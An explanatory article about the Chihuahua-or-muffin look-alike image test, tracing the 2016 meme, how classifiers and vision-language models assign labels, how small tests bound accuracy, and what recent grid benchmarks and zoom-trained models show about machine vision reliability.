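# The Chihuahua-or-muffin test: what look-alike images measure about machine vision, and why they say little about reliability

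## The Chihuahua-or-muffin test and how a machine labels a picture

The Chihuahua-or-muffin test is an informal test of machine vision in which a computer program labels each photograph in a set as either the face of a Chihuahua or a blueberry muffin. The photographs come from an internet joke of March 2016, whose maker put them together because the dogs and the muffins look so much alike. Other look-alike tests also use pictures from different classes that people chose for their resemblance, such as puppies and bagels or Labradoodles and fried chicken. People sometimes call such pictures "adversarial", but that word has narrower technical uses, and nobody altered these photographs to deceive a machine.

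Much of the test's appeal is that anyone can run it in a minute and understand the result. This simplicity also tempts people to infer from a pass how far they can trust the program with other pictures.

### From a joke to a stock slide

Karen Zack made the picture to amuse people. She was then a freelance assistant director in media production, according to NPR's *Canine Or Cuisine?* (2016), and posted on Twitter as @teenybiscuit. She had started the previous November with ducklings, which reminded her of plantains in a frying pan. She told the Las Vegas Review-Journal in *Puppy or bagel?* that she googled pictures of animals and food and put them together when she spotted a resemblance. Barnes reports in *Hilarious Twitter Ingeniously Pairs Pictures of Animals with the Foods They Look Like* that Zack saved sixteen pictures to her phone, mixed the two subjects and posted a screenshot. She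 chose the pictures by eye, without using any program's mistakes as a guide.

Know Your Meme's *Puppy or Bagel* dates the Chihuahua grid to 9 March 2016 and counts upwards of 19,900 retweets in the next 24 hours. (The copy of the post that Boston 25 News embedded bears the date 10 March, probably a matter of time zones.)

People soon linked the joke to computers. Somebody collected the grids on the picture-sharing site Imgur under the title "Deep Learning Training Set", as Business Insider noted in *The Internet is going nuts over these pictures comparing animals to baked goods*. Deep learning, the method behind most image recognition, uses examples to adjust the settings of networks with many layers. By 21 March a blogger had run Zack's pictures through ImageIdentify, an image-recognition function from the software company Wolfram Research. *On Labradoodles and Fried Chicken* reports a hit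 rate of about 50%, using a definition of a hit that it acknowledges is loose, and says the function was very good at identifying guacamole and parrots.

A year later the grid was common in talks about AI. Mariya Yao, writing for TOPBOTS in 2017, said that everyone in the industry, including her, loved putting it in presentations. She then cut it into sixteen files, sent them to six commercial image-recognition services and concluded from their mistakes that a toddler still beat deep learning. That conclusion is now out of date, and people have since used the same picture to make the opposite point. In September 2023, OpenAI began to give users a version of GPT-4 that accepted images. *GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes* reported that early users flooded social media with their experiments. The muffin grid was among the pictures people tried. Quantum Bit wrote that countless people were amazed that GPT-4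 solved it, but also reported that the model made mistakes when a researcher shuffled the pictures.

Researchers also took up the 2016 joke, and were still using its photographs to test models in September 2026. *Muffin or Chihuahua?* (2024), a paper by Yue Fan and colleagues on images made up of several panels, takes its title from the meme and acknowledges a Twitter discussion of it. In *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, Helm and Gurevych (2026) built a dataset of muffin and Chihuahua grids to study how models zoom in on a detail, using base pictures from the files that accompany Yao's article.

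Informal trials of new models have moved on to other puzzles. After Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in 2026 as the new state of the art in vision, one reporter tested it and its rivals on new image problems. He reported in Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many of them, but Google's Gemini models could not.

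### What the crop takes away

Zack's grid has four rows of four thumbnails. In the dog pictures, the face fills the frame, with two dark, glossy eyes and a dark nose on a tan background. In the muffin pictures, a tan crust fills the frame, with blueberries roughly where the eyes and nose would be. pnote.eu's *Seeing like a neural network* points out that the likeness is strongest with the ears cropped out.

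An uncropped photograph of a Chihuahua is hard to mistake for a muffin because it shows two large pointed ears, a body, perhaps a collar, and a floor or lap that gives the scale. A muffin on a table has a paper case and a plate. A close-up removes these clues and keeps the colour and dark spots that the dog and the muffin share. Shrinking sixteen photographs to the width of a phone screen then removes most of the fine detail, such as whiskers and crumb. Helm and Gurevych say that snout, eyes and blueberries look very similar "from a distance", and Tasting Table's *An Animal-And-Food Photo Meme Is Taking Over The Internet* reports that its writer was helpless before the grids without her contact lenses. The muffins also have to be selected, because blueberries can land anywhere and the joke needs them to be arranged like a face.

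So the pictures are hard to tell apart partly because Chihuahuas and muffins look alike, but largely because of how the pictures are framed. A person who looks closely can still label every thumbnail correctly from what remains in the frame, and the test measures whether a program can too.

### From pixels to a label

The programs that Yao tried in 2017 were mostly classifiers. A classifier gives a picture a score for each label in a fixed list, called its label set. Someone has to choose the label set before the program can answer. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture for computer vision students, introduces the task with the words "assume given a set of possible labels" and gives dog, cat, truck and plane as examples.

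A classifier receives a photograph of a muffin only as numbers. Each pixel has three, for the strength of red, green and blue, as the tutorial *Image Classification* explains. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels therefore contains 150,528 numbers.

Many classifiers begin by sliding masks, which are patterns of a few pixels, over the picture and computing how well the picture matches each mask at every position. *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques* describes masks such as "light on the left, dark on the right" in the lowest layer of AlexNet, a well-known network of this type. Each later layer works on the results of the one before, so it can pick out somewhat more complex forms. pnote.eu summarises a 2013 study by Matt Zeiler and Rob Fergus that made these stages visible, with edges and gradients in the first layer, stripes and circles in the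 second, and dogs and bicycle wheels by the fifth. A blueberry would register first as a ring of edges and then as a dark disc.

The masks are learned rather than drawn by hand. Their values start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the network's results on a large collection of labelled photographs.

Near the end of this process, the network has reduced the 150,528 numbers to a much shorter list, called the embedding, that represents the picture. For each label, the classifier has one weight per number in the embedding. It computes the label's score by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have a clear meaning. The following example has three, and all its values and meanings are invented.

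| What raises the number | Value for this muffin | Weight for "muffin" | Weight for "Chihuahua" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark round spots on a tan ground | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Pleats of a paper case | 1 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Fine, short texture (crumb or fur) | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Score** | | **3.1** | **2.4** |

"Muffin" scores higher, 3.1 to 2.4, because of the paper case. The spots and texture alone slightly favour "Chihuahua". Cropping the pleats out of the same photograph sets the second value to 0. The scores then become 2.2 for "muffin" and 3.0 for "Chihuahua", so the label changes to "Chihuahua".

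Classifiers usually convert scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the label set also contains "bagel", with a score of 1.0, and "mop", with −1.0. The uncropped photograph gets 61% for "muffin", 30% for "Chihuahua", 7% for "bagel" and 1% for "mop". The classifier returns the label with the highest percentage, which is "muffin".

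These percentages depend on the label set as much as on the picture. If "muffin" is removed from the list, the classifier labels the muffin "Chihuahua" at 78%, because softmax divides 100% among whatever labels are on the list. If "cupcake" is added with a score of 3.3, the answer becomes "cupcake" at 43%. The network's representation of the photograph is the same in both cases. A high percentage means that one label scored well above the others on the list, which does not necessarily make that label likely to be right.

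Some products add a step before displaying a label. ImageIdentify estimates probabilities for several labels and then, according to Wolfram Research's *How it works*, chooses one to display by balancing correctness against specificity. It may therefore display the safe answer "dog" even when the network also gave the breed a fair probability.

### Models that answer in text

Most people who try the test today use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) explains that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all models of this type, and that a user uploads a picture and asks the model questions in ordinary language.

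The first stage resembles that of a classifier. A network converts the photograph into embeddings, typically one for each small patch. The model then processes these together with the words of the question and writes its reply one fragment of text at a time, scoring every fragment in its vocabulary as a possible continuation at each step. Scores still decide the answer, but they apply to pieces of text instead of a closed list of objects. The model can therefore reply "muffin", "a blueberry muffin in a paper case" or "I can't tell from this crop".

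The wording of the question can therefore limit the possible answers, as the label set does in a classifier. "Muffin or Chihuahua?" is a forced choice, which states the permitted answers, while "What is in this picture?" is open naming, which requires the system to find the name itself. Forced choice is easier because the question excludes bagels, teddy bears and every other breed of dog. It also gives the model a clue that the picture is likely to be deceptive, since anyone who knows the joke will recognise the two words together.

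Open naming is harder to mark. Several of the services in Yao's trial answered "bread" or "cookie" for a muffin and "dog" for a Chihuahua. "Cookie" is a success if the examiner wanted to know whether the service could tell food from an animal, but not if the examiner wanted the specific food. Someone must also read free-text replies. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4 instead, and had to limit most of their questions to yes-or-no or short answers to make automatic marking workable.

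### What an accuracy figure depends on

A test set is a collection of pictures with known correct answers, used to test a system. Ideally, the system wasn't trained on any of them. Accuracy is the share of the pictures that the system answers correctly, so 14 right out of 16 is 87.5%.

Such a figure means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing. In the simplest of Helm and Gurevych's tasks, the model must label a given cell as a muffin or a Chihuahua. The two occur equally often, so guessing scores 50% on average. With only sixteen pictures, a guesser can score well above that by luck: someone who tosses a coin for each will get twelve or more right about once in 26 attempts. Guessing can also be harder to detect when a test set has more pictures of one kind than the other. The joke project *Canine/Baked-Good Identification* announced an "incredible" accuracy of 66% from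 17 pictures of dogs and 32 of muffins. If it measured accuracy on those same 49 pictures, a program that always answered "muffin" would have scored 65%.

Measured accuracy also depends on the label set. The ImageNet contest, for years the main competition in image recognition, had 1,000 categories, so a random guess had a one-in-1,000 chance of being right. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) gives the winner's error rate as under 3%, but this was a top-five error, which counts a picture as solved if the correct label is among the program's five best guesses. On a two-label test, every picture would count as solved under that rule. Labels can also make the task hard for people. In an experiment in *Cognitive Relevance Transform for Population Re-Targeting* (2020), people using ImageNet's labels were 51.4% accurate, which the paper attributes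 to labels that most people could not match to the pictures.

Accuracy also does not show how a system reached its answers. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* points out that networks that equal people on ImageNet pictures do not necessarily process them as the brain does. In the invented example above, the system labeled the muffin correctly because of a strip of pleated paper. Another system might give the same label because it distinguishes crumb from fur, because the meme and its solution were in its training data, or by luck. Nobody could distinguish these systems using this photograph alone, but they would give different answers on a muffin without a paper case or a Chihuahua that no one has ever posted online.

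## Telling the two apart in a single picture

Yao's 2017 trial is out of date as a guide to machine vision, but it is still useful because she reported the services' answers as well as her judgments of them. Readers can therefore re-score the answers by a different rule.

### Six services and sixteen thumbnails

Yao tried six services: Amazon Rekognition, Microsoft Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, IBM Watson Visual Recognition, Clarifai and Cloudsight. Yao didn't specify that the choice was between muffins and Chihuahuas, so the task was open naming. Most services returned a list of labels, each with a confidence score, and Microsoft's added a caption. Cloudsight returned only a caption and took 10 to 20 times as long as the others. People helped write its captions, so they are poor evidence of what a machine can do alone.

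Google's service was the best at naming muffins. Its first label was "muffin" for six of the seven muffins Yao counted, and for the seventh it returned "snout" and "dog breed group". No other service put "muffin" first for any picture. The others gave labels such as "bread", "cookie" or "cupcake", and three of Microsoft's captions described muffins as stuffed animals or a teddy bear.

All six services recognised a dog in Yao's example picture of a Chihuahua, but some missed the breed. Clarifai's service returned twenty tags for every picture and never included "Chihuahua", according to the longer TOPBOTS version of her article, and Microsoft's never returned that tag either.

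Yao's count of seven muffins may be wrong. Helm and Gurevych, who reused her sixteen files in 2026, list eight muffins and eight Chihuahuas by file number. If they are right, Google's score was six or seven out of eight, depending on whether the service correctly labeled the muffin missing from Yao's count.

### Marking the answers again

Yao ruled in favour of the toddler on "figuring what's food and what's Fido", a question with two possible answers. Her count of six out of seven is for a harder question, whether the service's first label is the word "muffin". The table below scores the muffin pictures both ways and leaves out Cloudsight.

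| Service | First label is "muffin" | Answer is a food |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Amazon, Clarifai, IBM | 0 of 7 each | 7 of 7 each |
| Microsoft (captions) | 0 of 7 | at most 4 of 7 |

The score of 7 out of 7 relies on Yao's general description of these services' labels, because her article shows only a few of the replies in full. If that description holds for every picture, Google's service falls behind three of its competitors when "bread" counts as correct, although it leads by a wide margin on exact names.

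Microsoft's service does badly under both rules, although "teddy bear" is an odd mistake, since a teddy bear is neither food nor a dog. A forced choice would have excluded that answer, and nobody knows which of the two allowed answers the service would have given.

No toddler took part in the trial. A child who called the Chihuahuas "doggy" and the muffins "cake" would get every picture right under the food-or-dog rule, but none right if the examiner required "Chihuahua" and "muffin". If the food-or-dog rule applied to everyone, the child would beat Google's service by one muffin and Microsoft's by at least three, and tie with the other three services. The child would win easily only if the examiner applied that rule to the child and required exact names from the machines.

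The rule made an even larger difference in a comparison from the following year. *Deep Learning Approach for Very Similar Objects Recognition* (Togootogtokh and Amartuvshin, 2018) lists the labels that five of the services gave to six pictures, three of each kind. Only nine of the 30 labels are "Chihuahua" or "muffin", but all 30 correctly identify the picture as food or a dog, if Amazon's unexplained "B" stands for "bread". The two researchers mostly took the closest label among a service's first five or ten, rather than only its first. This may be why Amazon's service has the label "muffin" for two of the muffin pictures in their comparison but never put "muffin" first in Yao's.

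The appropriate rule depends on how the answers will be used. Yao wrote that choosing the best service would require clear goals, suitable test pictures and a measure of success, and she called this kind of research "highly unscientific".

The answer key can also be wrong. When Yao looked through the muffin pictures in ImageNet, she found that many showed cupcakes or other baked goods. A service that correctly answered "cupcake" for one of these would lose a point.

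### How much a small test can establish

Six out of seven is 86%, but a tester usually wants to know *p*, the rate at which the service would be right on a large supply of similar pictures. If the pictures are independent of one another, the chance of getting at least six out of seven right is 7*p*⁶(1 − *p*) + *p*⁷. For *p* = 0.42 this is about 2.5%, so a service that is right only 42% of the time has a small chance of doing as well as Google's did.

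At the other end, a nearly perfect service could have made one error by chance. The chance of at most six right is 1 − *p*⁷, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is 0.996. Statisticians call the range from 42% to 99.6% a 95% confidence interval, because ranges calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

The range is so wide that Yao's possible miscount hardly matters. Six out of eight would give a range of 35% to 97%, and seven out of eight would give 47% to 99.7%. With ranges this wide, the reversed order in the table above is also no reason to switch from Google's service to Amazon's, because their results differ by one muffin.

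A perfect score leaves more room for error than one might expect. A system with an error rate *e* gets a picture right with probability 1 − *e*, and *n* pictures in a row with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a flawless run, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For the sixteen pictures in the grid, *e* is 17%, meaning that a system that gets one picture in six wrong on average would still get all sixteen right about 5% of the time.

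The rule of three is a way to estimate the bound without a calculator. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so *ne* is about 3 and *e* is about 3/*n*. This estimate slightly overstates the bound for small tests and is almost exact for large ones.

| Pictures, all answered correctly | Exact upper bound on the error rate | Rule of three |
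|---|---|---|
| 7 | 34.8% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.00% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

A tester who wants to claim fewer than one error in a hundred therefore needs a run of about 300 pictures with no mistakes. The rule of three applies only to runs without mistakes. A single error among the sixteen pictures raises the upper bound from 17% to 26%.

These calculations assume that the tester drew the pictures at random from the kind that matter. Zack chose hers for their resemblance, so at best the bound applies to other pictures she might have picked, not to an ordinary snapshot of a dog in a garden.

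The calculations also assume that each picture is an independent trial, which altered copies of the same photograph are not. Helm and Gurevych's test with single pictures contains 400 images, and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, a small vision-language model, labelled 89.5% of them correctly in a forced choice. But the images are rotated, flipped, blurred or otherwise altered versions of Yao's sixteen files, about 25 of each, so they show only eight different muffins. Failing on nearly all versions of just two photographs would account for all 42 errors. The test can still show how well the model handles rotation and blur.

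### Training a program for this test alone

A programmer can also build a classifier with only two labels, "muffin" and "Chihuahua". Togootogtokh and Amartuvshin did this on a MacBook. They collected 500 pictures of each, mostly from the internet, though 200 of the 1,000 came from a university's collection of pet photographs.

A thousand pictures are too few to train a large network from scratch, so the researchers used transfer learning, which reuses parts of a network already trained for another purpose. They started from VGG19, which was trained on about a million ImageNet pictures. Its early layers detect edges, which are as useful for recognizing muffins as for recognizing anything else. The researchers kept the settings of the existing layers fixed and trained a small new part on top of them, ending in a softmax over the two labels. They also flipped and rotated their pictures to add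 variety.

They reported an accuracy "close to 98%" and declared the problem fully solved. Their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that firm. They don't describe a separate set of test pictures, and their published procedure also uses the test pictures to help choose which version of the network to keep. A network chosen for doing well on certain pictures will tend to do better on them than on new ones. As written, the procedure also adds flipped copies of the test pictures to the training data, though this may be a notation error.

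They also list an "accuracy" between 0.97 and 0.99 for each of nine especially similar pictures. A classifier's answer to a single picture is either right or wrong, so these figures are presumably softmax scores, which do not measure how often the classifier is right.

A high accuracy on this task is plausible all the same, because two labels make for an easy job. With scores *m* for "muffin" and *c* for "Chihuahua", softmax simplifies to

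share for "muffin" = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*m* − *c*))).

Only the difference between the two scores, muffin minus Chihuahua, matters. Training increases this difference for pictures of muffins and reduces it for pictures of Chihuahuas, and any visible feature that tends to differ between the two sets of pictures will help. With uncropped photographs, a classifier could rely on ears, collars and paper cases without having to handle the resemblance that made Zack's grid funny.

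When Yao tried the commercial services on ordinary ImageNet photographs, she saw how much recognition depends on such cues. The services easily recognised a Chihuahua with bulging eyes and pointed ears but had more trouble with dogs in costume. In one such picture, IBM's service labelled the hats but missed both the dog and the person.

Anyone can now download pictures for building a similar classifier. The *Dataset Card for the Dog vs. Food (a.k.a. Dog Food) Dataset* on Hugging Face, a website where people share data and models, describes 1,000 pictures of dogs and 2,000 of fried chicken and muffins. The card includes a warning to allow for this imbalance when judging a model.

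The dataset's makers took the pictures from the internet and labelled them by the search terms used to find them, so nobody needed to look at a picture to label it. If a search for "muffin" returned a picture of a dog called Muffin, the picture would be labelled as food, and a classifier that recognised the dog would be marked wrong.

A three-label version of the collection, also on Hugging Face, separates chicken from muffins and has 1,000 pictures of each kind. Its documentation is unreliable. The training and test sets add up to 2,500 pictures instead of 3,000, and the description of the labels is left over from the two-label version. It lists 0 as dog and 1 as food, but in the data 0 is chicken and 1 is dog.

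To find out which cues a classifier uses, a tester has to separate them, for example by photographing a muffin on a lawn or a Chihuahua behind a plate. Yao tried something similar for fun with cupcakes shaped like dogs. Google's service gave "dog like mammal" a score of 0.89 and "cake" 0.79, while Clarifai's gave "food" 0.99 and "mammal" 0.96. A test with only ordinary muffins and Chihuahuas would not have revealed this uncertainty, because in those pictures the shape and the material suggest the same answer.

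### When the picture shows something else

A classifier with two labels gives one of them to every picture, even a picture of a bicycle. Suppose the bicycle scores −5 for "muffin" and −9 for "Chihuahua". Both scores are low, which suggests that the picture shows neither. But they differ by 4, which the formula above converts to 98% for "muffin". A rule that rejects all answers below, say, 90% would accept this one.

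The services in Yao's trial seem to have avoided this problem by scoring labels separately. Google's 0.89 and 0.79 for the cupcakes add up to more than 1, which two softmax shares cannot do. Separate scores let a service assign both labels, or neither if all the scores are low. If the invented classifier converted each score separately with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), the bicycle would get less than 1% for either label.

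This helps only if unfamiliar objects get low scores, and training on only muffins and Chihuahuas doesn't teach a classifier to score other objects low. A service that can answer "both" also may not do so. When Yao submitted a photograph of a Chihuahua with a muffin, only the results from IBM and Cloudsight included any food, and IBM's suggestions included takoyaki, gyoza and cannoli.

The obvious fix is to add a third label, "neither", which requires training pictures of things that are neither muffins nor Chihuahuas. That category has no natural limits, so the programmer may include bicycles, for example, but overlook mops.

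The same difficulty can arise in a food-diary app, which names the dish in a photograph to estimate its calories. If the app's labels are all dishes, it has no correct label for a pet. If a user photographs a cream-coloured Pekinese asleep on a cushion, the highest score will go to a dish that also looks pale, round and soft, perhaps a steamed bun. More training pictures of steamed buns would not fix this, because the app would still have to choose a dish. It needs to check first whether the picture contains any food.

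Some food diaries are replacing the older kind of picture analysis with large language models. The company behind the Japanese app Oishii Kenko did so in May 2026, according to ASCII.jp's *AI献立・栄養管理アプリ「おいしい健康」、LLMを用いた画像解析機能を提供開始 写真1枚で食事記録を支援*. The company acknowledged that users often had to correct the earlier estimates by hand, and said the new model would do better by considering the whole photograph in context. A model that answers in text can reply "this is a dog". But an instruction to estimate the calories and salt in a meal implies that there is a meal, so the model may give an estimate even when the photograph shows a dog.

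Asken, another Japanese food diary, got a new picture analysis feature in October 2026. According to the headline of ケータイ Watch's *食事管理アプリ「あすけん」に新画像解析機能、メニュー正解率向上・パーソナライズも* (2026), it names dishes correctly more often. If the test includes no pictures of pets, that rate could rise to 100% without the app getting any better at noticing a Pekinese.

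## Telling them apart in a grid of pictures

Yao cut Zack's grid into sixteen files before submitting it, which suited services that label a picture as a whole. A vision-language model can take the grid as a single image, and a user can then ask about all sixteen cells or just one.

Suppose a user asks whether the third cell in the second row of a four-by-four grid shows a muffin or a Chihuahua. The model has to find that cell, keep its contents separate from those of the eight cells around it, and tell eyes from blueberries in one sixteenth of the picture. It may fail at any of these steps even if it would label the same thumbnail correctly when shown it alone. The wrong answer is the same whichever step fails, so we can't tell from it which one did.

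Finding a cell in a grid can be hard even when its contents are easy to recognise. In *A visual task that's hard for GPT-4o*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, someone showed three models a row of numbers from 1 to 5 with white and coloured cells below them, and asked which numbers were above a yellow region. GPT-4o answered 2 and 4, GPT-4 answered 4 and 5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 2 and 5, so at least two of them were wrong. The example is old, since the models date from 2023 and 2024, but resemblance can't explain the mistakes because yellow doesn't look like white.

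### GPT-4 and Gemini on two grids

In *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond*, Lu, Qian and colleagues (2024) tested several models on 232 hand-made cases, including two look-alike grids from the internet, one of dogs and fried chicken and one of muffins and Chihuahuas. They asked what was in each grid's sixteen cells. According to their caption, GPT-4 identified every object in both grids, while Google's Gemini Pro identified half.

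The answers printed above the caption don't quite support this. In the table below, M stands for muffin, D for dog or Chihuahua and F for fried chicken.

| Row | Muffins: Gemini Pro | Muffins: GPT-4 | Chicken: Gemini Pro | Chicken: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M D M D | M D M D | D F D F | D F D F |
| 2 | D M D M | D M D M | D F D F | D F D F |
| 3 | D M D M | M D M D | D F D F | F D F D |
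| 4 | D M D M | D M D M | D F D F | F D F D |

If GPT-4 was right about every cell, Gemini was right about eight cells in the chicken grid and twelve in the muffin grid, so "half" is accurate only for the chicken grid.

Random guessing would also score half on average, and Gemini's list for the chicken grid seems to depend little on the picture, since it alternates between "dog" and "fried chicken" from the first cell to the last. A program given only the names of the two things in the grid could have produced the same list. A language model writes each answer as a continuation of the answers before it, so Gemini may have kept alternating once the pattern began.

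GPT-4's answers for the muffin grid also form a regular pattern, a perfect chessboard. This isn't a mistake if the muffins were arranged that way, but it makes the result less informative, because a model could get all sixteen cells right by identifying two or three and continuing the pattern. A random arrangement would have prevented this.

Some of the open-source models had trouble with the layout itself. One listed seventeen cells instead of sixteen, put them in one row and labelled every one "Dogs". Another, Qwen-VL, printed only the coordinates of the first muffin cell.

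### Pictures that every model can read alone

To measure how much difficulty the grid adds, a tester needs pictures that the models can already recognise one at a time. *Muffin or Chihuahua?*, by Fan and colleagues, introduces such a test, MultipanelVQA (VQA stands for visual question answering). The muffins appear only in the paper's opening example, where GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 to accept images, tells a muffin from a Chihuahua in single pictures but struggles with the same content in a grid.

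For the main part of the test, a script placed two to eight pictures on a blank 1,000-by-1,000-pixel canvas. It added them one at a time, keeping the picture the questions were about in the same place. Each canvas came with three questions: whether any or all of the pictures contained a certain thing, what the picture at a stated position showed, and which of several positions held a described picture. This synthetic part has 6,300 questions, and another 300 concern real posters and web pages.

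Before composing the canvases, the researchers showed the models in the study each picture on its own and kept only the pictures that every model read correctly. Each model therefore starts from 100%, and its losses come from the arrangement rather than from unfamiliar objects. This inference has a small weakness, because more than half of the benchmark's questions have yes-or-no answers. If the filter's questions were similar, some pictures will have passed on a lucky guess, and part of the later loss will come from wrong guesses on those pictures.

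GPT-4o had the highest average of the eight models, in a trial of June 2024. The table gives its results on the synthetic part.

| Question | GPT-4o | People | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do any or all of the pictures contain it? | 94.3% | 96.8% | 47.2% |
| What does the picture at this position show? | 83.0% | 97.1% | 43.5% |
| At which position is the picture described? | 49.0% | 94.0% | 24.4% |
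| **Average** | **75.5%** | **96.0%** | **38.4%** |

GPT-4o's average score hides a large difference between tasks. The model did nearly as well as people on questions that didn't depend on position, but fell 45 points behind them when it had to say where something was. It would have been far more reliable for checking whether a page of thumbnails included a muffin than for choosing which thumbnail to click.

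When a picture joins others on a canvas, it gains neighbours and loses detail. The loss can be large, because a vision-language model converts its input image into a limited number of embeddings, known as visual tokens. LLaVA, an open-source model in the study, shrinks its input to 336 by 336 pixels and represents it with 576 tokens. A picture 200 pixels wide covers 4% of the canvas, so it gets about 23 tokens, rather than the 576 it would get on its own.

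Fan and colleagues separated the two effects. They first erased the neighbours, leaving the small target alone on the canvas, and every model improved. They then enlarged the target to fill the whole input, and every model identified it correctly. For most models, erasing the neighbours helped more than enlarging the target, so a typical model in the study could identify many of the small pictures when nothing else was on the canvas.

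Similar neighbours are a particular problem in a muffin grid, because its maker chose every picture to resemble the others. When the researchers replaced the neighbours with generated pictures less similar to the target, GPT-4o's average rose from 74.8% to 78.3% and Gemini Pro Vision's from 74.2% to 81.3%. Three of the weaker models got slightly worse, but all three had started less than 15 points above random answers, where small changes are hard to interpret.

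Numbering the pictures didn't reliably help. On questions about the picture at a stated position, GPT-4o's score fell from 81.6% to 73.3% when numbered captions appeared on the canvas, and was 79.0% when the question also mentioned the number. Gemini Pro Vision's score fell from 80.0% to 75.2% with the captions alone, but was 83.3% when the question also mentioned the number.

### From one cell to 256

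Helm and Gurevych published the most thorough test with muffins and Chihuahuas, a dataset of 3,600 square images, in September 2026. The images range from 1,024 to 8,192 pixels on a side, and from a single cell to a 16-by-16 grid. Each cell has a number printed in its upper left corner. The muffins and Chihuahuas are arranged at random, so a model can't find the right answers by assuming a chessboard pattern.

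For 2,000 of the test images, the model has to say whether a specified cell contains a muffin or a Chihuahua, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the other 1,600, every cell but one shows a Chihuahua, and the model has to give the number of the cell with the muffin. The second task has fewer images because it requires more than one cell. Each accuracy below is for Qwen 2.5 VL 7B on 400 images, before the researchers trained it to zoom.

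| Grid | Visual tokens per cell, at most | Labels the named cell | Finds the only muffin | Finding it by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 5,000 | 89.5% | – | – |
| 2 × 2 | 1,250 | 86.5% | 90.25% | 25% |
| 4 × 4 | 313 | 83.5% | 76.0% | 6.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 78 | 69.25% | 56.75% | 1.6% |
| 16 × 16 | 20 | 57.75% | 1.75% | 0.4% |

The accuracy scores understate the decline in the first task, because half of all guesses are right. If the model can read a share *s* of the cells and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, so *s* is twice the accuracy minus 1. By this estimate, the model read 79% of the single pictures but only 15.5% of the cells in the largest grids. Its 57.75% accuracy on those grids is still better than chance, since pure guessing on 400 questions would score that high only about one time in a thousand.

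In 8 by 8 grids, the model found the lone muffin 56.75% of the time. To succeed that often by labelling all 64 cells correctly, it would have needed an accuracy of 0.5675^(1/64), or 99.1%, on each cell. Its accuracy was only 69.25% on a named cell in such a grid, and 89.5% even on a picture shown alone, so it must have been doing something other than labelling each cell.

A likely explanation is that it compared the cells and picked the one that stood out. The grids would make this easier, because all 3,600 images use altered copies of Yao's sixteen photographs. An 8 by 8 grid with one muffin has 63 Chihuahuas from only eight photographs, so each photograph appears about eight times on average. The muffin is the only picture without a near-copy in the grid, so a program could find it without being able to recognise a muffin.

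The dataset's 272,400 cells are plenty for measuring how accuracy changes with grid size, but this reuse makes them weak evidence about pictures of other muffins.

### How much of a cell reaches the model

The researchers limited each image to 3.92 million pixels. Qwen 2.5 VL uses one visual token for every 784 pixels, so an image of that size gets 5,000 tokens, or 19.5 for each of the grid's 256 cells. The smallest images, 1,024 pixels wide, get only about 1,340 tokens, or about five per cell.

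A larger file doesn't necessarily help, because the system shrinks large images before the model processes them. A square image can be at most 1,980 pixels wide after shrinking, so a model without a zoom tool receives the versions of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 pixels at practically the same size. A user who submits a sharper screenshot may likewise gain nothing.

Other systems divide up pictures differently, but their tokens can still be shared out among the thumbnails in the same way. *A Picture is Worth 170 Tokens* starts from the fact that OpenAI charged 170 tokens for each tile of 512 by 512 pixels in GPT-4o's high-resolution mode. If Zack's grid exactly filled one tile, each thumbnail would get about eleven tokens. The model also received an overview of the whole picture worth 85 tokens, which adds about five more per thumbnail.

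A zoom tool lets the model use its tokens on one part of the picture. The model first gives the coordinates of a rectangle, a program returns that part as a new image, and the model then answers the question. Helm and Gurevych trained Qwen 2.5 VL to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries various responses and training makes the better ones more likely. They rewarded correct answers and added a bonus that was larger when the model's reasoning after the zoom fitted the chosen crop better than a deliberately misplaced one.

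After this training and a further round on difficult search problems, the model labelled 78.25% of named cells correctly in 16 by 16 grids. The same trained model scored 58.75% without the zoom tool, so nearly all of the improvement over the original 57.75% depended on zooming. The photographs are only 186 pixels wide, and the model already receives each cell in the larger images at about 124 pixels, so zooming can restore only a moderate amount of detail. It has a much greater effect on the number of tokens, because the system enlarges every crop to at least 500 tokens.

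A zoom tool alone was not enough to improve accuracy. Pixel-Reasoner, an earlier model trained to zoom, scored 57.5% on the largest grids without its tool and 55% with it. Accuracy depended most on whether the crop covered the whole cell, because a crop that misses the target is useless, while one that is too large only wastes some tokens. Across the eight zooming models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with the average share of the target inside the crop, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation, but only 0.43 with the share of the crop that the target filled.

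The trained model also zoomed in when zooming was unnecessary. When a single picture filled the image, its accuracy fell from 79% without the zoom tool to 74.25% with it, well below the 89.5% it scored before training. In the largest of these images, 96% of its zooms went to the cell number printed in the corner. It had learned to zoom in on the number, which helps locate a cell in a crowded grid but misses the chihuahua or muffin when there is only one cell.

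Finding the lone muffin remained difficult. The best result on 16-by-16 grids was 34%, from a version trained with a simpler bonus for using the tool whenever the answer was right. Mini o3, a model that could zoom up to 32 times per question, found the muffin in about 20% of these grids and sometimes gave no answer.

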